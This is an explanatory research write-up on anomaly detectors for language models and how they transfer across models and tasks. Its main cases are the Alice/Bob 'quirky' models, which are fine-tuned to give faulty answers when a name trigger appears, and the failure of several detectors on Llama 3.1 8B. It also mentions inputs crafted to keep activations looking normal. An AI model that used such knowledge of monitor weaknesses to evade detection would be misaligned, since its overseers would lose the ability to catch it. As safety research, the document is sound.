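# How well anomaly detectors for language models transfer across models and tasks

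## What an anomaly detector is and what it means for one to transfer

An anomaly detector for a language model is a scoring rule that gives high scores to inputs on which the model's internal activity looks unusual. As the model processes text, each of its layers computes vectors of numbers called activations. To build a detector, researchers record the activations on a trusted set, a collection of examples on which the model behaves normally, and fit a statistical description to them. New inputs whose activations are far from that description get high scores. Someone can then inspect the input, block the model's answer or remove the example from the training data.

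The main attraction of anomaly detection is that it needs no examples of misbehaviour, since nobody has yet observed some of the failures that most worry safety researchers. But its results have been uneven. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many different detectors on two language models and found some that separated normal from anomalous inputs almost perfectly on particular tasks, but none that worked across all the models and tasks. Transfer is the extent to which a good result in one setting carries over to another. The term covers three questions, and an experiment that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

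### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

Checking a model's outputs catches many problems, but a model can produce a correct output through a process that nobody would want to rely on. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane". The classifier may be responding to the features of an airplane, or to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker has trained it to associate with that label. If the picture does show an airplane, the answer matches the ground-truth label either way. Behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as the checkerboard, is present in the input is called a backdoor.

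Mechanistic anomaly detection, the research programme built around this problem, comes from Paul Christiano and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in 2022, uses the example of a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a machine-learning model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The model might predict an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a robber will swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in each case, so inspecting them can't show whether the diamond is safe. Christiano proposed gathering situations in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, finding an explanation of how the model arrives at its prediction in those situations, and checking whether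 that explanation still applies to each new input.

The general version replaces the diamond with a function f, which stands for the model together with some property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the training set, f varies around its average E[f] for ordinary reasons. Given a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] those reasons explain.

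In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu illustrated ordinary outlier detection with a factory that measures every widget it makes and refuses to sell any that lies more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead examines how a model reaches its output. If a model that learned to add receives larger numbers than it has ever seen, the input is unusual, but Xu would not want an alarm if the model adds them by the same procedure as before. Conversely, a model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way.

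Drawing that line is hard, as Christiano recognized from the start. If the trusted examples contain no robberies, a clever and welcome defence against a robber is also a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, and a detector may flag it just as it would flag tampered cameras. Moving a detector to new data exposes it to a lot of harmless novelty, so this conceptual problem becomes a practical one.

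Nobody has yet defined "reason" or "mechanism" precisely enough to settle such cases. Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), called finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the hope still had no mathematically well-defined form and that work on it was "mostly on the back burner". Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that the likely bottleneck is finding explanations of a network's behaviour at all.

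The experiments on language models test a more modest claim, that statistically unusual activations are a usable sign of an unusual mechanism. They may not be, because, as Keenan and colleagues point out, an attacker can craft inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while the activations stay close to normal. Their own method uses the model's loss (its error measure) instead of activations. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records whether the loss on the new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted examples. A weak correlation counts as a sign of an anomaly. This score is also relative to a trusted set, so the distinctions below apply to it as well.

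### From activations to a score

Jenner and colleagues describe a detection task as consisting of a model, a source of trusted inputs and a source of untrusted inputs, each of which may be normal or anomalous. Johnston and colleagues used a typical detection procedure. They ran the trusted prompts through the model, saved its activations at various layers and fitted a detector to them. They then ran the test prompts through the same model and used the detector to score the resulting activations.

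The commonest fit treats the trusted activations as a single cloud with a centre and a shape, and scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives the formula for language-model activations:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the activation vector of the new input, and μ is the mean of the trusted activations. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely activations vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. Johnston and colleagues used the plain version, in which both μ and Σ come from the trusted set. *Local Sparsity* uses the same name for a detector that takes the mean from safe examples only and the covariance from the whole training pool.

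A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. The trusted mean is at the origin, and the trusted examples have variance 4 (a standard deviation of 2) along the first coordinate and variance 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5) along the second, with no correlation between them. The squared distance is then x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25. The point (3, 0) gets 9/4 = 2.25. The point (0, 1.5) gets 2.25/0.25 = 9, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is only half as large. It scores higher because it is three standard deviations from the mean along the second coordinate, while (3, 0) is only 1.5 standard deviations away along the first.

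Correlation matters in the same way. If both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, trusted examples lie close to a diagonal line. The point (1, 1), which is on that line, has a squared distance of about 1.05, while the point (1, −1), which is off it, has a squared distance of 20. A simplified "diagonal" Mahalanobis distance, which ignores correlations, would give both points a squared distance of 2.

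This weighting suits the problem if anomalies tend to appear in directions where normal activations vary little. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how activations change from one layer to the next and finds the most informative deviations in dimensions where clean inputs produce little variation.

The same weighting can also flag harmless inputs. If the trusted examples all happen to be alike in some harmless respect, the variance in the corresponding direction is close to zero, and the first input that differs in that respect can get an enormous score. Xu gave Filan the example of a model trained only on data from before 2023 and used in 2024, when the date alone takes a value that never occurred in training.

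Real activations have thousands of coordinates, 4,096 per layer in Llama-3-8B. A full covariance matrix of that size has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse when there are fewer trusted examples than coordinates, so the formula cannot be used as written. To get around this, *Local Sparsity* adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it, and *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses the diagonal version. For one of their other scores, Johnston and colleagues first projected the data onto the directions in which the trusted set varies at all. Each of these choices changes how much weight goes to directions in which the trusted set varies little.

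The last step in practical use is to set a threshold, so that inputs scoring above it raise an alarm. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* calibrates its threshold with a leave-one-out procedure, which excludes each calibration example from the fit in turn. A simpler method would be to set aside some trusted examples and choose the score that only one in a hundred of them exceeds. Both methods assume that future normal inputs resemble the trusted ones. Xu made the related point that with a million clean samples, and new inputs from exactly the same source, a detector could flag everything unfamiliar and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million inputs. That low rate is no longer guaranteed once the source changes.

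### Measuring how well the scores rank

Most studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and three anomalous inputs score 3, 5 and 6. The anomalous input with score 3 scores higher than two of the normal inputs, and the other two anomalous inputs score higher than all three. The anomalous input therefore has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tied pair would count as half.

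A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5 on average. Values well below 0.5 also occur, when the anomalous inputs look more typical than the normal ones. Labelled data would allow this to be fixed by reversing the score, but the user of an anomaly detector has no labels to show that it needs reversing, so in practice such a value is a failure.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it, and it doesn't measure whether an existing threshold still works. A detector can also have a fairly high AUROC but miss most anomalies at the low false-alarm rates a deployed system would need.

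### Online, offline and supervised

Detectors differ in what data they may use before scoring. Johnston and colleagues call a detector online if its designers fit it only to the trusted set, and offline if they may also use the test inputs as an unlabelled batch. The Mahalanobis distance above is an online score.

One of their offline scores fits one Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) to the trusted activations and another to the test batch, then compares how probable each test input is under the two. An input that is unlikely under the first but likely under the second probably belongs to whatever is new in the batch. Another score, which they call quantum entropy, rescales the test data by the trusted covariance to find directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted set did. It gives extra weight to deviations along the directions where this excess is largest.

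Offline detection suits a developer who can tolerate some failures, collect them as they arise and improve the detector over time. Online detection is for cases where even the first failure does serious harm. Access to the whole test batch also helps less when anomalies are rare. If one input in a million is anomalous, the anomalies barely affect the distribution of the test data, while harmless differences between trusted and test data affect all of it.

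A supervised probe reads the same activations, but it is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled normal and anomalous examples. If all the known anomalies in the two-dimensional example lie near (3, 0), a probe would learn to rely on the first coordinate and ignore the second. The Mahalanobis detector, which is fitted without labelled anomalies, gives these anomalies a squared distance of about 2.25, barely above the trusted examples' average, which is 2 in two dimensions. If the next kind of anomaly lies at (0, 1.5), the detector gives it a squared distance of 9, but the probe misses it because it ignores the second coordinate.

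Jenner and colleagues list the lack of labels as a key challenge of mechanistic anomaly detection, since with labels for the untrusted inputs the task would be ordinary supervised learning. Probes and anomaly detectors also tend to fail for different reasons when the data change. A probe may rely on something peculiar to the anomalies it was trained on, whereas an anomaly detector may treat too narrow a range of inputs as normal. Results for one are therefore weak evidence about the other, even when both are evaluated by AUROC on the same dataset.

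### Three questions about transfer

Refitting tests whether a method still works when someone fits it again for a new model or task. The researcher keeps the recipe, for example "Mahalanobis distance on the activations of layer 16", but collects new trusted examples and computes a new mean and covariance, so no fitted values carry over. If the refitted detector works, the recipe is general, but each new use requires a new trusted set.

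Frozen transfer to new data is harder. The model, μ, Σ and usually the threshold stay the same, but the inputs come from another task or source. In the two-coordinate example, the new task's normal inputs might cluster tightly around (0, 1.5) and its anomalous inputs around (0, 3). The old detector then gives the normal inputs squared distances of about 9 and the anomalous ones about 36. The anomalous inputs still score higher, so AUROC stays high, but a threshold that suited the old task will probably flag nearly everything. If the anomalous inputs cluster around the origin instead, they score close to 0, below the normal inputs, and AUROC also falls towards 0. Refitting on trusted examples from the new task would move the centre to (0, 1.5) and, if the spread stayed the same, fix both problems. A method can therefore pass every test that allows refitting even if a detector built with it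 fails on new data when frozen.

A more basic obstacle to frozen transfer between models is that the mean and covariance refer to the coordinates of one network. Another network may have a different number of coordinates. Even if the number is the same, there is no reason to expect the 17th coordinate of one to correspond to the 17th coordinate of the other when the networks were trained separately. Either the second network has to be closely related to the first, such as a fine-tuned copy, or someone has to construct a mapping between their activation spaces. Johnston and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features, on a base model and reused them on its fine-tuned copies, but they still fitted the anomaly scores from scratch.

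Their comparison of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B is perhaps the most direct evidence that success depends on the model, but it tests only refitting. For each task, they fine-tuned a copy of each model to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others (a "quirky" model), then fitted new detectors to each copy. They did not use any detector fitted on Mistral to score activations from Llama. A low score on Llama therefore means that the recipe failed to produce a good detector there. It does not show how well a detector fitted on Mistral would work on Llama unchanged.

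Even these refitted scores involve a difference between the trusted and test data. The trusted prompts came from the easiest quarter of the questions, and the test prompts came from the hardest quarter and used character names that did not occur in the trusted set. A poor AUROC could mean that the faulty rule had little effect on the activations, or that the harder questions and new names moved the normal prompts' activations so far from those of the trusted prompts that the anomalous prompts no longer stood out.

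## The first quirky-model test and the effect of varying the names

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiments with named characters in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They looked for patterns in a model's activations that track the truth even when the model's output is untrustworthy. They therefore needed models that give wrong answers on cue despite being able to give right ones. They made 96 of these by fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) eight base models from the Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral families on each of twelve sets of questions.

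Seven of the sets test facts or language: country capitals, the hemispheres of cities, city populations, book authorship, school science (SciQ), text sentiment, and natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether one statement follows from another. The other five test arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring. In every set, prompts that mention Alice are labelled with the correct answer, and prompts that mention Bob are labelled with the answer from a fixed but unreliable rule.

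### Two of Bob's rules

All the questions have two possible answers, so an addition prompt proposes a result and the model judges it. Alice uses the true sum, while Bob uses the sum with its first digit increased by one. For 34 + 25, Alice's result is 59 and Bob's is 69. If the prompt proposes 59, the label is "true" for Alice and "false" for Bob. If it proposes 69, the labels are reversed, and if it proposes 58, the label is "false" for both.

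The Population questions ask whether a character thinks that a place has more than 30,000 inhabitants. The public Hugging Face collection *Quirky Models and Datasets* shows the labels for fifty places. Alice's label is yes for Leiria in Portugal and no for Enola, a small place in Pennsylvania, and Bob's labels are the reverse. Bob's labels fit a rule based only on country, with yes for every listed place in the United States, China, India or Mexico and no for all the others.

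Bob is often right by luck. The two characters agree on 21 of the fifty places, including Richmond, where both say yes. A prompt that mentions Bob still counts as anomalous in these cases, because the model is supposed to have reached the answer by Bob's rule. Richmond is therefore like the picture of an airplane with a checkerboard on it, because the output is correct and only the way the model reached it is suspect.

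Before testing anomaly detectors, Mallen and colleagues checked whether the correct answer could still be read from the activations when the prompt mentioned Bob. They trained supervised probes to tell true answers from false ones and applied them to Bob's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those used for training. So the right answer was usually still readable from the activations when the models gave Bob's answer, and a detector might be able to notice the conflict without having any examples of it.

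### A detector built from probe outputs

The anomaly detector worked in two steps. First, the researchers trained a probe at each layer on only easy questions about Alice, using the model's own answers as labels. No label marked a prompt as anomalous, and none of the training prompts were about Bob, so the whole procedure counts as an anomaly detector and not as a supervised probe.

In the second step, the researchers represented each prompt by the probes' predictions, one per layer. A model with 32 layers gives 32 numbers per prompt, instead of the thousands of coordinates in each layer's activations. The researchers fitted a mean and covariance to these numbers on the trusted prompts and scored each new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance.

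This might work because the Mahalanobis distance increases when predictions break correlations found in the trusted data. Suppose the probes in the middle and late layers nearly always agree on Alice's prompts, because the model settles on an answer and keeps it. If the model first works out the true answer on Bob's prompts and then overrides it, the middle layers will point to one answer and the late layers to the other. Each prediction is ordinary on its own, but the combination breaks the strong correlation between the layers.

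### Fitting on easy questions, testing on hard ones

Each question has a difficulty rating. The researchers fitted the detector on the easiest quarter of the questions and tested it on the hardest quarter. This split imitates a situation where a supervisor can check a model's work on simple problems but needs the detector for problems that nobody can check. In the earlier terms, this is frozen transfer to new data within a single model and task.

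The size of this shift depends on the dataset. In later experiments, EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, plotted the layer 16 activations of a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on Population. The plot used principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Normal and anomalous prompts separated along the first component. Trusted prompts were well apart from normal test prompts along the second, so the activations for harmless questions had shifted too. The same kind of plot for Sentiment, at the same layer, showed no separation between trusted and test prompts or between normal and anomalous ones. The change in difficulty may therefore have tested transfer only mildly on Sentiment, or not at all.

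The Population ratings also show that "difficulty" can be a crude measure. The rating is minus the logarithm of the population, so the easiest questions are about the largest cities, for which the right answer is always yes, and the hardest are about the smallest places. Nine of the fifty places on the Hugging Face list, including Siaya in Kenya and Plungė in Lithuania, have a rating of 0 or −1, which would correspond to a population of one or ten people. Presumably the source data had no proper figure for these towns, so the formula put them among the hardest questions.

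### The first result

The detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the datasets where the models had learned the quirk strongly. Scores varied by dataset, as they did in the later experiments, and were low on capitals, SciQ and authors. The results by dataset leave out Population, probably because the easy Population questions all have the same answer, so a probe has nothing to distinguish.

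The prompts contained a shortcut, so the 0.95 result is less impressive than it looks. It looks strong because the detector had seen no anomalies and the test questions were harder than the trusted ones.

### The name gave the answer away

Every normal prompt mentioned Alice and every anomalous prompt mentioned Bob. EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could achieve perfect accuracy on such data just by checking which name was present. Since the trusted prompts all mention Alice, a detector could flag any prompt that doesn't, even without any information about Bob.

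The researchers never gave the detector the text of the prompts, but the activations depend on that text, including the names. Suppose one coordinate varies with the name. The trusted prompts all use the name Alice, so this coordinate barely changes among them. Say its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.01. A hard question about Alice also gives a value near 0. If a question about Bob gives a value of 1, that coordinate alone adds 1/0.01 = 100 to the question's squared distance, regardless of how the model answers.

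The original detector scored probe predictions instead of raw activations. EleutherAI expected varied names to make little difference, since a good probe for the model's answer should ignore the name, but nothing in the training data would have trained the probes to do so. As long as the name never changes, a probe can give weight to a direction affected by the name without making extra errors. On the first prompt about Bob, its prediction can then shift for a reason unrelated to the answer.

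In this benchmark, the name causes the faulty behaviour, so a detector that catches the name catches the anomalies. EleutherAI was concerned that realistic triggers are likely to be much subtler than a single word that appears in every anomalous prompt and in no normal one. A supervisor would learn little from this benchmark about how useful a detector that depends on such a word would be elsewhere.

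### Sixteen names on each side

The repair was to replace each character with a group. EleutherAI, and then Johnston and colleagues in the full paper, made a list of 16 "Alice-like" names, which go with correct answers, and a list of 16 "Bob-like" names, which go with the faulty rule. They fine-tuned the models on prompts that used all 32 names, so that each model could learn which names belonged to which group. Only then did they divide the data for the detectors:

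| Split | Behaviour | Difficulty | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Alice | below the 25th percentile | first four Alice-like names |
| Alice untrusted | Alice | below the 25th percentile | the same four, with different questions |
| Bob untrusted | Bob | below the 25th percentile | first four Bob-like names |
| Test | Alice and Bob | above the 75th percentile | last twelve names of each group |

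The trusted and test splits share no names or questions. Every name in the test split is new to the detector, so a new name no longer indicates Bob.

In the invented coordinate above, the four trusted names might now lie at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, giving a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.625. An unseen Alice-like name at −1.5 and an unseen Bob-like name at 1.5 would each add 3.6 to the squared distance, so this coordinate no longer helps tell them apart.

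The larger set of names also gave the models more to learn. According to Johnston and colleagues, the models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to treat the two groups differently. On the authors and capitals questions, EleutherAI found that its models overfitted (memorised the training examples at the expense of performance on new ones) before they learned Bob's rule. It dropped both question sets, which left ten sets.

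### Which datasets became harder

EleutherAI ran its original detector, which was based on probe predictions, on the new data and found that it did significantly worse than with single names. Johnston and colleagues made a similar comparison on Mistral 7B with a simpler detector, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. With varied names, its score rose only on modular addition. It did the same or worse, and in many cases "much worse", on the other nine datasets: Population, NLI, SciQ, Sentiment, Hemisphere, addition, subtraction, multiplication and squaring.

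The loss is harder to quantify. EleutherAI's best average with an online detector on the repaired data was 0.87, compared with the original 0.95. The 0.08 difference does not isolate the effect of the names, because the 0.87 comes from a different detector, a single base model and a somewhat different collection of datasets.

The size of the drop also depends on how the detector combines layers. Johnston and colleagues plot a mean AUROC, which elsewhere in their paper means the average over detectors that each use a single layer. This average can be low even when the layers together contain all the information needed to detect the anomalies. On the repaired Population data, EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.635 across single layers but reached 1.000 when it combined their scores. On some datasets, varying the names may therefore have made many single-layer detectors worse while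 leaving the anomalies perfectly detectable from the layers combined.

### How much of the 0.95 came from names

Johnston and colleagues take the drop as support for their suspicion that the name had been revealing which cases were anomalous. That is the natural reading, and it means that the 0.95 measured how well the detector recognised a change of name and all its effects on the model, rather than faulty reasoning alone.

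But the drop doesn't show that the name accounted for the whole difference, because the repair removed the shortcut and also gave the normal test prompts unfamiliar names. With only four names in the trusted set, the detector had little basis for judging how much names normally vary, so part of the drop could come from names that were new but harmless. Putting eight or twelve Alice-like names in the trusted set, and keeping the rest for the test, would help to separate the two effects. If the scores recovered, the problem was that the trusted set was too narrow.

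The fix also leaves a subtler version of the shortcut. The test names are new to the detector, but the model saw all 32 during fine-tuning and had to learn which group each belonged to. To treat the groups differently, the model must represent the difference somewhere in its activations. A detector may respond to this representation of a "Bob-like name" without picking up anything about how the model then answers the question.

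The result on modular addition is evidence for this worry. Johnston and colleagues list that dataset among those on which Mistral failed to learn the quirk, yet detection there was very good. If the model hardly behaves differently for the two groups of names, a detector that tells them apart is probably not detecting Bob's faulty arithmetic. More likely, the fine-tuned model had learned to distinguish the groups without learning to answer differently for them.

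Another EleutherAI experiment suggests that some of the change from Alice to Bob happens very late in the network, and in the same place for unrelated tasks. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the character and estimated how the output would change if they replaced part of the Alice prompt's activations with the corresponding part from the Bob prompt. One connection, between the feed-forward blocks of layers 30 and 31, appeared to play a large role in switching behaviour on several datasets. This method can't serve as an anomaly detector because it needs known examples of Bob's behaviour. EleutherAI also raised the possibility that the model computes both answers for every prompt and chooses between them at the end, which would fit the earlier finding that probes can often recover the true answer on Bob's prompts.

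If that is how the models work, most of the computation is the same for both characters, and a detector mainly has the choice itself to find. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that the distance between the average Alice and Bob activations explained the detectors' scores well. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since two different ways of reasoning would also push the averages apart. A stronger test would fine-tune a model to sort the same 32 names for a harmless purpose, such as a change in writing style, while answering every question correctly. If the detector flagged the second group just as strongly, its score on the quirky models would be little evidence that it detects faulty reasoning.

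## The same detection methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B

All the results so far on the repaired data came from copies of Mistral 7B. EleutherAI had also fine-tuned Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, but it set them aside while it developed its detectors on Mistral. It planned to test the detection methods later on a model it had not used to select those methods.

The researchers needed to repeat the tests on Llama 3.1 8B because they had tried so many detectors on Mistral 7B. Their summary covers 19 online detectors and seven offline ones, and when 26 methods are tried on the same data, the best score is usually partly luck. They also chose the best single layer for each detector by its AUROC, which requires labels that a real user would not have. On Mistral, the best online detector averaged 0.87 and the best offline detector averaged 0.94.

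On Llama 3.1 8B, the methods worked about as well as before on arithmetic and did poorly on everything else. Johnston and colleagues published the full comparison in April 2025.

### How the detectors work

Each detector combines a feature (a set of numbers recorded for each prompt) with a rule for scoring those numbers against the trusted set. The simplest feature is the activations, which the researchers took from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They computed a Mahalanobis distance at each layer and combined the distances into one score.

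The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted set as a single cluster, which can be misleading. Suppose the trusted activations form two tight clusters along one coordinate, at −1 for prompts with the answer "no" and at 1 for those with the answer "yes". The mean is 0, so an input at 0 gets the lowest possible score even though no trusted example is near it.

The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids this by comparing an input with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. Roughly, it divides the input's distance from those neighbours by their typical distance from their own neighbours. An input inside either cluster scores about 1. If neighbouring points in each cluster are 0.1 apart, the input at 0 is about 1 away from its nearest neighbours and scores about 10.

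Activations show what the model has computed, but not which parts of the computation affect the answer. Attribution patching estimates those effects. A direct method would replace the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) with its average value, run the rest of the model and record the change in S, the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Repeating this for every head on every prompt would be slow, so attribution patching uses an approximation:

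ΔS ≈ (a′ − a)ᵀ ∂S/∂a

Here a is the head's actual output, a′ is the replacement, and the gradient ∂S/∂a measures how quickly S changes with the head's output. Suppose the output has a single coordinate with a value of 3, an average of 1 and a gradient of 0.5. The estimated effect is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1, so replacing the head's output on this prompt with its average would lower S by one unit. The detector collects the effects of all the heads in a layer and scores them by Mahalanobis distance or LOF. The researchers hoped that some intervention inside the model would switch its answer from Bob's to Alice's when the two disagree.

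Another feature, which the researchers call probe shift, adds a probe to this procedure. They train the probe at some layer to predict the model's own answers on trusted prompts, then compare how changes to earlier heads would affect the probe's prediction with how they would affect the model's output. If the model reaches Bob's answers in a different way, the two effects may no longer match. Like the original detector based on probe outputs, probe shift needs no labelled anomalies.

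EleutherAI's researchers tested two further features only on Llama. The first was the set of active features from a sparse autoencoder. Its simplest score, called L₀, counts the features active on a test prompt but not on any trusted prompt. The second came from a normalising flow, a trained, reversible function that maps the complicated distribution of activations onto a simple one. The researchers scored the mapped activations either by their probability under the simple distribution or by their Mahalanobis distance from the mapped trusted set. They trained the autoencoder and the flow on the base Llama model and applied them at layers 23 and 29.

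Quantum entropy, the offline score introduced earlier, rescales the data so that the trusted activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the test batch then has a variance near 1 in most directions but 6 in one, it probably contains two groups that differ along that direction. The score blends the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along that direction, so thousands of uninformative directions are less likely to hide the difference. EleutherAI noted that quirky models suit this approach because Bob always uses the same strategy. The test batch therefore contains many examples of one kind of anomaly. If each anomaly were of a different kind, the batch would help much less.

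Two other methods failed on Mistral. A supervised probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642. A score based on how far the model's answer moved when the question was repeated after a hint ("One answer is no") averaged 0.506.

### Average scores

Johnston and colleagues report these average AUROCs for the detectors that they tried on both models:

| Feature | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference |
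|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 | 0.075 |
| Activations | LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.084 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 | 0.188 |
| Attribution | LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 | 0.120 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 | 0.194 |
| Probe shift | LOF | 0.852 | 0.737 | 0.115 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 | 0.145 |

Every method did worse on Llama. The methods developed only for Llama did not help. The L₀ score and the Mahalanobis distance after the normalising flow both averaged 0.737, almost the same as the plain Mahalanobis distance, and the flow's own probabilities gave only 0.581. EleutherAI suggested that fine-tuning, or the unusual format of the prompts, had moved even normal activations away from the distribution the flow learned on the base model.

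Across question sets and layers, the Mahalanobis scores on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with the LOF scores and 0.99 with the L₀ scores. Most activation-based detectors apparently relied on the same distinction and so succeeded and failed together, which means the rows of the table are not independent evidence of a gap. The correlation with attribution-based LOF was lower, at 0.60, and in a number of cases attributions did modestly better than chance where activations did not. However, simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve detection.

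The attribution results also give little support to the idea behind that method. If the effects of attention heads reveal a switch from Alice's answer to Bob's, detection should be easier on questions where the two answers differ. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was instead lower on those questions than on questions where Alice and Bob agree (0.609 versus 0.682 on Llama, and 0.811 versus 0.831 on Mistral).

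### Making the averages comparable

The Mistral figure of 0.816 is lower than the 0.871 that EleutherAI had published for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. EleutherAI's figure is an average over nine question sets, with all layers combined. Johnston and colleagues' detailed tables have no combined-layer result for this detector on Mistral, only an average over single layers and a result for layer 25. Over the same nine sets, these come to 0.757 and 0.836, so neither matches 0.816.

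The 0.816 may come from a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that measures distance only along the top principal components. The best online score that Johnston and colleagues list for Mistral on Sentiment, 0.760, is not in their detailed Sentiment results, but it matches what EleutherAI had reported for this variant. Substituting the variant for the plain Mahalanobis distance also reproduces their other per-dataset averages for Mistral. However, the variant averages 0.828 over the nine sets, so the exact origin of 0.816 remains unclear. The 0.871 is a better comparison for Llama's 0.741, because both were computed using the plain Mahalanobis distance with the layers combined.

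The headline averages understate the gap between the models for the activation-based detectors, because Llama's averages include squaring, an easy set with a score of 1.000, and Mistral's do not. Over the nine sets that the models share, the Mahalanobis distance averages 0.871 on Mistral and 0.712 on Llama, LOF averages 0.846 and 0.745, and quantum entropy averages 0.936 and 0.767. The attribution and probe-shift averages need no correction because they cover all ten sets on both models.

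The combined-layer results by question set show where it comes from:

| Question set | Mahalanobis, Mistral | Mahalanobis, Llama | Quantum entropy, Mistral | Quantum entropy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
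| Squaring | – | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.491 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.517 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.365 | 0.637 | 0.386 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.541 | 0.975 | 0.789 |

The Population and Hemisphere tasks account for more than two-thirds of the gap between Mistral and Llama in Mahalanobis detection performance. On both tasks, detection was perfect or nearly perfect on Mistral and close to chance on Llama.

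Hemisphere is not a fair test, though. Johnston and colleagues report that Llama did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently on Hemisphere, NLI or SciQ, so there was no faulty behaviour for a detector to find. They write that they left such cases out of their results, but the published Llama averages match the detailed scores only if all ten sets are included.

Both models learned the quirk and have scores on the five remaining sets: addition, subtraction, multiplication, Population and Sentiment. Across these sets, the Mahalanobis distance has an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.81 on Llama, and quantum entropy averages 0.99 and 0.87. The whole difference comes from Population and Sentiment, so the clearest evidence that the same methods fail on Llama rests on only these two sets, and mostly on Population, where AUROC drops by about 0.5.

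This evidence is narrow, but it is enough to cause concern. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and it gave the research a lower priority.

### Averages over many detectors

Johnston and colleagues also summarise each question set by averaging over their online detectors:

| Question set | Mistral mean | Llama mean | Mistral best | Llama best |
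|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
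| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

On the five arithmetic sets, the means average 0.90 for Mistral and 0.92 for Llama. On the other five, they average 0.69 for Mistral and 0.50 for Llama. Detection on Llama seems slightly easier than on Mistral for arithmetic, but no better than guessing on the other sets.

Llama's slight advantage on arithmetic comes from the choice of detectors. The Mistral means include the weak rephrasing score and, on most sets, the misconception probe, neither of which the researchers ran on Llama. The Llama means include the sparse autoencoder and normalising flow detectors, most of which were nearly perfect on arithmetic. Four online detectors have combined-layer scores on both models: LOF on activations, both attribution detectors and LOF on probe shift. Averaged over these four, Mistral is slightly ahead on arithmetic excluding squaring (0.96 to 0.91) and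 further ahead on the five other sets (0.73 to 0.52).

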